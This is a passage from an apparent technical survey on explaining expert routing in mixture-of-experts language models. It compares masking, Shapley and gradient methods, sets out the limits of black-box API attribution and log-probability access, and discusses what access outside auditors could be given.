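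Exact Shapley values require a run for every possible choice of which windows to mask. Cutting 96 steps into windows of five leaves 20 windows, the last with a single step, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, choices. Sampling random orders of the windows takes far fewer runs. The fully masked and unmasked runs are the same for every order, so each order needs 19 further runs, and 100 orders need 1,902 runs in total. RPATH takes 50 milliseconds to record one run, so that's about a minute and a half. If a window's contribution varies from order to order with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error after 100 orders is 0.02. Halving that error takes four times as many orders.

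| Method | Runs for a 96-step series | At a change of expert | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of one margin | 1 forward, 1 backward | Misses the jump | Curvature and saturation |
| Central differences | 192 forward | Misses it or reports a huge slope | Step size |
| Masking, one window size | 21 forward | Includes it | Redundant or interacting windows |
| Masking, four window sizes | 81 forward | Includes it | The same, plus long unnatural masks |
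| Shapley values, 20 windows, 100 orders | 1,902 forward | Includes it and divides it | Sampling, and mostly masked inputs |

Abraha and Lucet object that SHAP, a popular family of methods for estimating Shapley values, treats time steps as independent and so destroys trends and seasonal patterns. This is a good argument against masking scattered single steps. It applies less to Shapley values for whole windows, though many of the runs would still mask half the windows in a series, which leaves it further from normal data than masking one window would.

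For a single routing decision, the gradient takes far less compute than masking, as the table shows. But a forward run with hooks records every router at every time step, so the same 81 masked runs can explain all 1,152 routing decisions in a 96-step series (12 layers times 96 steps). Masking may therefore need less compute to map the whole model's routing, while the gradient needs less when only a few decisions matter.

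### Predicting routing from recordings

Recorded routing can also be used to train a second model that predicts which experts will run. Lasy and colleagues compared several such predictors on about a million tokens. The simplest is a lookup table that predicts the experts each vocabulary token is most often routed to. Another version also uses the previous token. Their best predictor uses a separate linear classifier for each expert, trained on the sparse autoencoder features active on the token. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the 128 largest entries of the raw hidden state.

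The table gives the F1 scores for gpt-oss-20b, averaged over experts.

| Layer | Token lookup | With previous token | Largest raw entries | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.472 | 0.535 | 0.519 | 0.569 |
| 8 | 0.442 | 0.511 | 0.638 | 0.702 |
| 12 | 0.296 | 0.356 | 0.586 | 0.730 |
| 16 | 0.343 | 0.406 | 0.559 | 0.439 |
| 20 | 0.369 | 0.411 | 0.630 | 0.789 |

At layer 12, sparse features predict routing far better than the token alone (0.730 against 0.296), the widest gap of the five layers. At layer 4, the token and the one before it predict routing nearly as well as the features do. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that, in OLMoE, the token's embedding directly influences routing mainly in the first layers. At layer 16, the features do worse than the raw entries. Lasy and colleagues suspect the cause is the autoencoder, which reconstructs the hidden state less accurately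 there than at the other layers.

The predictor needs many features. Its score at layer 12 falls to 0.185 with only the strongest feature on each token, and reaches 0.632 with the strongest 32. So even an accurate prediction may not reduce to a short explanation.

Engineers also predict routing to save time when a model is too large for the GPU's memory. Software can then load the next layer's experts before the router selects them. *MoE-CORE* (2026) describes a system that does this by running the next layer's router early, on the hidden state from the current layer. *LayerScope* (2025) mentions a predictor called SiDA that is correct more than 90% of the time on Switch-Base-128, a model with 128 experts per layer. Both methods can be useful for loading experts without showing which words led to a selection.

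A predictor with readable inputs comes closer to an explanation, but it can still rely on something that merely accompanies the cause. Suppose an expert responds to columns of numbers, and nearly all such columns in the recorded text come from financial reports. A predictor that relies on financial vocabulary would do well on new passages from the same collection. To test whether the columns or the financial content matter, the analyst could replace the financial figures with a column of rainfall data, or rewrite the report as prose, and see which version the router still sends to the expert.

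Prediction is therefore weaker evidence than intervention for a claim about causes. But prediction covers a million natural tokens, while an intervention tests a few altered ones that may be unnatural. The two work well together if the analyst uses the predictor to find candidate causes, then removes them from the hidden state and reruns the model. The predictor needs no gradients, whereas the expert descriptions by Lasy and colleagues do.

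### Labels for whole experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, have a language model describe each expert directly, without using features. They find the passages where the expert has the largest effect on the hidden state, measured as its gate weight times the length of its output vector, gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖. The language model writes a one-sentence label from the top 20 passages and the three vocabulary tokens that the expert's output most promotes where its effect peaks. For example, one expert in the last layer of OLMoE-1B-7B appears to close brackets in LaTeX. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in such narrow tasks more than in broad subjects.

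To check a label, a second language model reads 20 passages, 10 on which the expert was active and 10 on which other experts were, and classifies each by whether it fits the label. In selected layers of OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the F1 score was above 0.8 for most experts. Answering yes every time would score 0.67 on this balanced test.

Lasy and colleagues tested the same labeling method under harder conditions and got average F1 scores of only 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 on OLMoE. They used 15 positive and 85 negative passages per expert, which lowers F1 by itself. A judge that accepts 80% of positives and 20% of negatives scores 0.80 on the balanced test and 0.55 on the unbalanced one. Their judge was also stricter, and their positive passages came from the expert's ordinary tokens instead of the ones where it had the most effect. A label based on the tokens where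 an expert has the most effect may describe those tokens well and still miss most of the others that the router sends to that expert, so ordinary tokens are the more relevant test for explaining routing. However, Lasy and colleagues were comparing this method with their own, and the best estimate for other uses may lie between the two results.

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether labels predict what happens on new text. They took 10 random experts from each of three OLMoE layers and had a language model write 20 prompts for each expert, using only the expert's label. Each prompt contains a word that should activate the expert and a later target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the second "the" should activate the expert, and "room" is the target. They ranked all the experts in the layer by how much each one's output directly raised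 the target word's score.

In most cases, the labeled expert was the top contributor or among the top eight. OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. The labels still predict routing much better than chance, since a randomly chosen expert would run on about one token in eight.

The control result is weaker than it sounds. On prompts written for other experts, the labeled expert stayed inactive in 80% of cases. If the test looked at one token per prompt, a random expert would stay inactive in 87.5% of cases, so the labeled experts would have run slightly more often than chance.

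Herbst and colleagues call this causal attribution, but they didn't remove any experts. An expert's direct contribution to a word can be large even if the model would predict the word just as well without that expert. This is a real possibility in OLMoE, where most removals do little harm. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating labels as tentative and checking them by removing experts and testing on unfamiliar text.

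## What can be learned about routing through an API alone?

RPATH records which experts ran, but customers of most closed models don't have the access this requires. They can send prompts through an API and read the answers, sometimes with the probability of each token. In general, these outputs don't determine which experts ran, and more precise probabilities would not help.

### Why outputs don't determine routing

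*Router Drift Control* gives a simple construction. Suppose a layer could run either of two sets of experts that are the same except that one contains expert A and the other contains expert B. The layer's output is the same in both cases under three conditions:

1. The experts common to both sets have the same gate weights in each.
2. A has the same gate weight in its set as B has in the other.
3. A and B compute the same output for this hidden state.

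If two routing choices produce the same layer output and the rest of the computation is the same, every token probability is the same too. For example, if experts A and B each have a weight of 0.4 and each return (2, 1), the layer adds (0.8, 0.4) whichever one runs. An analyst couldn't tell which expert ran, even from the exact probabilities.

Sending more prompts doesn't settle the original question, even though A and B may behave differently on them, because the analyst doesn't know which experts processed those prompts either. Expert numbers are also arbitrary. If a developer swapped experts 7 and 12 along with their rows in the router, the model would give the same outputs for every prompt.

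Two experts in a trained model probably never compute exactly the same output, but near-ties seem to be common. In experiments by Yoon and colleagues, most tokens were predicted confidently, and on those tokens even the best alternative set of experts barely changed the prediction. Someone could use differences this small to identify which experts were selected only if they already knew what each set of experts computes.

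A sharp change in the output between two similar prompts isn't good evidence of a switch in routing either, because models without experts also respond sharply to small edits, such as adding the word "not".

Extra knowledge can narrow the possibilities, by an amount that depends on what the analyst knows:

- If the API serves a model with open weights, the analyst can run a copy and read the routing there. The copy will still differ on some close decisions, as Ma and colleagues found when they compared two engines with the same weights.
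- If some layers select experts by token ID, as in DeepSeek-V4, the lookup table and the prompt's tokens are enough to determine the selection in those layers.
- If the analyst knows only the number of experts and the value of k, almost everything remains open. A layer that selects 4 of 128 experts has 10,668,000 possible sets.

One could also assume that every set of experts affects the output probabilities in a distinct way. The outputs would then determine the routing in principle, but identifying which set produced a given effect would require the weights.

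### Explaining the answer instead

Black-box methods can still show which parts of a prompt affected the answer. The simplest is leave-one-out, which deletes one sentence at a time and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes. Nguyen points out that the test must rescore the original answer, because generating a new one from the edited prompt doesn't measure that change in probability.

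In a mixture-of-experts model, the measured change includes the effect of any expert switches the deletion caused. It also includes everything the sentence contributed through attention, and an API user can't separate the two.

Leave-one-out needs a call for every sentence, and it gives a score of zero to two sentences that each suffice on their own. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, instead test different combinations of sentences and use the results so far to choose the next combination. They score a set of sentences S by the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens r₁ to r_T, given the question Q:

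V(S) = (1/T) Σₜ log P(rₜ | Q, S, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

Their method, CAMAB, assumes that each sentence adds a fixed amount to this score, so that V(S) is roughly a constant plus the weights of the sentences in S. It then works as follows:

1. Start with a rough belief about every weight, centered on zero.
2. Draw a random value for each weight from the current belief.
3. Keep only the sentences whose drawn values are positive, and ask the model how probable the original answer is with just those sentences.
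4. Update the belief with the result, and repeat until the budget of calls runs out.

The method soon includes sentences that clearly support the answer nearly every time, and includes uncertain ones only some of the time. The final average weights are the attribution scores.

Pan and colleagues compared CAMAB with SHAP and ContextCite, allowing 40 calls per answer. ContextCite fits a linear model to random subsets of sentences and favors explanations that use few sentences. To test each method, they deleted its top-ranked sentences and measured how much the answer's average log-probability fell, with a larger drop being better. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries.

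| Dataset | Sentences deleted | CAMAB | SHAP | ContextCite | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.429 | 0.024 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 0.717 | 0.648 | 0.632 | 0.103 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 1 | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.358 | 0.073 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 5 | 1.129 | 1.041 | 1.025 | 0.389 |
| TyDi QA | 1 | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.429 | 0.069 |
| TyDi QA | 5 | 0.893 | 0.872 | 0.631 | 0.373 |

A drop of 0.521 means the typical probability of an answer token fell by about 41%. All three methods were far better than random, and CAMAB's lead over SHAP was small on two datasets. CAMAB's advantage is clearest when few calls are available. On HotpotQA, with one sentence deleted, CAMAB scored 0.501 after 20 calls, compared with 0.265 for SHAP. After 100 calls they were nearly equal, and with five sentences deleted SHAP was slightly ahead (0.747 against 0.730). CAMAB may stop improving because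 it rarely tests combinations without the sentences it already favors. Pan and colleagues warn that it can settle on a suboptimal answer, and that broader sampling may work better when many calls are available.

For 78% of 200 HotpotQA questions, CAMAB's top-ranked sentence was one that people had marked as supporting the answer, compared with 68% for SHAP and 5.5% for random scores. This is weaker evidence than the deletion test, because a model may reach the right answer without using the sentences that people would use.

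Finding a few influential sentences is easier than scoring every token accurately. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) study how many evaluations it takes to estimate all n leave-one-out values to within an error ε. They prove that, for functions that meet a smoothness condition, the number grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε, unless testing all n tokens directly takes fewer. Halving the error therefore takes slightly more than twice as many evaluations, however long the prompt is.

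The lower limit in this proof applies even if every evaluation also returns gradients, so it also applies to API customers, who get no gradients. But they can't use the algorithm that reaches the limit, because it needs backward passes. The smoothness condition is also doubtful for a mixture-of-experts model. It requires a Taylor series at the full prompt to predict the output with a token removed, and the series can't account for a jump in the output between those two inputs.

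### Estimating a gradient from queries

Gradients don't strictly require a backward pass. An analyst who can nudge the numbers in an input can estimate the gradient of an output F by moving all of them at once in a random direction u:

ĝ = u · (F(x + hu) − F(x − hu)) / 2h

Here each entry of u is +1 or −1 at random, and h is a small step. Suppose F has slopes of 3 and −1 in its two inputs. Along (1, 1), the slope is 2 and the estimate is (2, 2). Along (1, −1), the slope is 4 and the estimate is (4, −4). The average of the two estimates is (3, −1), the true gradient.

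With many inputs, the estimate from one random direction is very noisy. For d inputs, its expected squared error is d − 1 times the squared length of the gradient, and averaging N estimates divides that error by N. A prompt of 1,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers per embedding has 4,096,000 inputs. Reducing the typical error to 10% of the gradient's length would take about 410 million random directions, or 819 million forward passes. Central differences, which move one number at a time, would take about 8.2 million passes, or nine and a half days at ten passes per second.

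A single score per token takes far fewer passes. The gradient-times-input score for a token is the slope of F as the token's whole embedding grows or shrinks. An analyst can estimate it with two passes per token, one with the embedding multiplied by 1 + h and one with it multiplied by 1 − h, for a total of 2,000 passes for the same prompt.

None of the three procedures works through a text API, because it accepts text and not embeddings. Adding 0.001 to every number in the embedding of "cat" gives a vector that belongs to no word, so no text will produce it. The smallest change a customer can make is to replace, insert or delete a token. The closest equivalent is to delete random sets of sentences and fit a linear model, as ContextCite does, but this measures the average effect of large changes, not a slope.

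If an API accepted embeddings, an analyst could estimate how the answer's probability responds to each one, but this wouldn't reveal the routing. To estimate the slope of a routing margin, the analyst would also need the API to return router logits.

### What the major APIs return

CAMAB needs log-probabilities, and several of the best-known closed models don't provide them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting.

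Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, why the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the two newer models. The reply was that this is intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities.

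Anthropic lets developers call Claude through OpenAI's software library, but the log-probability setting has no effect, according to documentation from 2025. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) left the Claude and GPT-5 families out of a comparison of models because neither gives users log-probabilities.

| Model | Log-probabilities through the API |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
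| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning effort set to "none" |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | No |
| Claude | No |

APIs that provide log-probabilities may do so only for the tokens the model generates and a few top alternatives, but CAMAB needs the probability of a whole answer that the analyst supplies. Questions with two possible one-word answers avoid this problem, because both answers usually appear among the alternatives. Chlenski and colleagues subtracted the log-probability of "no" from that of "yes" (or the equivalent labels) and measured how this difference changed when they deleted a sentence.

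If an API returns only text, the analyst has to turn each new answer into a number. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) describes several methods for this, called scalarizers. One measures how similar the new answer is to the original. This gives a usable score for any API, but the score also varies because models choose tokens partly at random.

Averaging out that randomness takes many calls. Suppose a model says "yes" 60% of the time with the full prompt and 50% of the time without one sentence. With 100 answers to each version, the standard error of this 10-point difference is 7 points. Reducing it to 2 points takes 1,225 answers per version. Testing each of 20 sentences this way, plus the full prompt, would take 25,725 calls. Setting the temperature to zero would remove most of the randomness, but GPT-6 models don't support that setting while reasoning either.

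### Explaining an open model in place of the closed one

An analyst could instead get an answer from the closed model and use an open model to explain it. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) calls the closed model once, then uses a smaller open model to calculate how probable that answer is when different parts of the prompt are masked. Picov and Goru used GPT-4o mini as the closed model and Qwen-8B as the open one.

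They marked the five words they considered most influential in each of 50 multiple-choice questions, then checked how well the scores picked out those words. Qwen, the stand-in, reached an F1 score of 0.508, compared with 0.368 for gSMILE, a method that queries the closed model repeatedly. On AUROC, a measure of ranking quality for which random scores give 0.5, Qwen scored 0.563 and gSMILE 0.431, so neither ranking was much use. The test also measured agreement with people's judgment, not the effect of removing a word from GPT-4o mini's input, so Qwen could do well even if it relied on entirely different words from GPT-4o mini.

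Chlenski and colleagues tested more directly whether one model can stand in for another. They gave 11 open and closed models the same yes-or-no questions about short passages, deleted one sentence or one word at a time, and compared the effects across models. They measured agreement by r², the share of the variation in one model's scores explained by a straight-line fit to another's. The median r² over pairs of models was 0.718 for the predictions, 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences and 0.168 for the effects of deleting single words.

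Part of this gap arises because most models answer correctly. Among questions whose answer was "true", median agreement was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for deletion effects. Among those whose answer was "false", it was 0.407 and 0.429. These results are too mixed to conclude that models generally agree on answers but disagree on reasons. Still, agreement on deletion effects was far below the 0.913 or more that Chlenski and colleagues estimate for repeated runs, so a stand-in misses much of how another model responds to deletions.

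The quality of a stand-in model also depends on the prompt, and is best where the explanation is already fairly obvious. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B to predict which sentence in a passage had the largest effect on GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen named the right sentence 82% of the time. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right 63% of the time, and chance was 29%. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time.

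*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates (2026)* describes a stand-in model trained to explain a closed model's answers. It learns from the closed model's prompts and responses which prompt sentences fit which response sentences, and once trained, it needs no further API calls. But this method has the same weakness as predicting routing from recordings, because a prompt sentence may fit the response without having caused it.

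These methods all explain a model's answers. Using a stand-in model to explain routing is much harder to justify, because two models can give identical outputs while running different experts. They may have different numbers of experts or layers, and expert 7 in one has no natural counterpart in the other. Ahrac and colleagues' comparison of two balancing methods showed that similar training doesn't guarantee similar routers either.

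Chlenski and colleagues found that the amount of attention each sentence received was very similar across open models, with a median r² of 0.904, but accounted for almost none of the variation in another model's deletion effects (0.002). Similarly, even if a stand-in's routing resembled the closed model's, the same experts might not matter for the answer.

An analyst can check a stand-in model's explanation of a closed model's answer by deleting a few sentences from the closed model's prompt and seeing whether the answer changes. An explanation of the closed model's routing can't be checked this way, because the API doesn't show which experts the model used.

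### What outside auditors could be given

Auditors of AI systems often have no more access than customers do. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) found in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that recent audits of the most advanced systems relied mainly on queries. They argue that access to weights, activations and gradients lets auditors attack a model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it. They also recommend giving auditors information about training and deployment, such as documentation, data and internal evaluation results, to help them design better tests.

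The identification problem strengthens this case for any claim about experts. If a developer says a safety measure works by keeping certain experts from running, no number of queries can confirm it. But many audits don't depend on such claims. An auditor who wants to know whether a model gives different loan advice to men and women can change the applicant's name and compare the answers, without knowing which experts ran.

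*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum, because it provides direct evidence of how the system behaves and works for any design. It also warns that overly broad access can damage a company's competitive position or help bad actors exploit the system's weaknesses. This is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, since the minimum may not be sufficient, but the two differ on how much more access to provide and to whom.

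Another objection is cost, which varies a great deal with the kind of access. Providing gradients requires a separate copy of the model, while recording routing traces barely slows down a serving engine. Developers could therefore offer a level of access between queries and the full weights.

| What the developer provides | What the auditor could learn | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
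| Routing traces for the auditor's own prompts | Which experts ran, and which edits changed the selection | Slightly slower serving, and disclosure of the number of experts |
| Router logits as well | How close each decision was | Disclosure of more detail about the router |
| Gradient scores calculated on the developer's machines | Which words probably favored one expert over another | A separate copy of the model and its backward passes |
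| Reruns with chosen experts removed or replaced | How much those experts affected the answer | Engineering work and many more runs |

The form of the results affects whether they expose trade secrets. Returning the gradient of a routing margin at the router's input would disclose part of the model, because that gradient usually comes directly from the router's weights. A developer could instead propagate the gradient back to the prompt and return one score per token. For a 1,000-token prompt with 4,096 numbers per embedding, the auditor would get 1,000 numbers instead of about 4 million, and could still see which words mattered.

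Traces also raise a privacy problem if auditors study real use. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* indicates that a record of selected experts can reveal much of the original text. Developers would therefore have to protect traces of customers' prompts about as carefully as the prompts themselves. Auditors can avoid this problem by using traces of prompts they wrote themselves.

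All four options require the auditor to trust the developer's software. An auditor can't verify a trace by comparing it with the model's answers, because different selections can produce the same answers. The auditor, or a third party that both sides trust, would have to inspect the software that records the trace and watch it run on the model that customers use.
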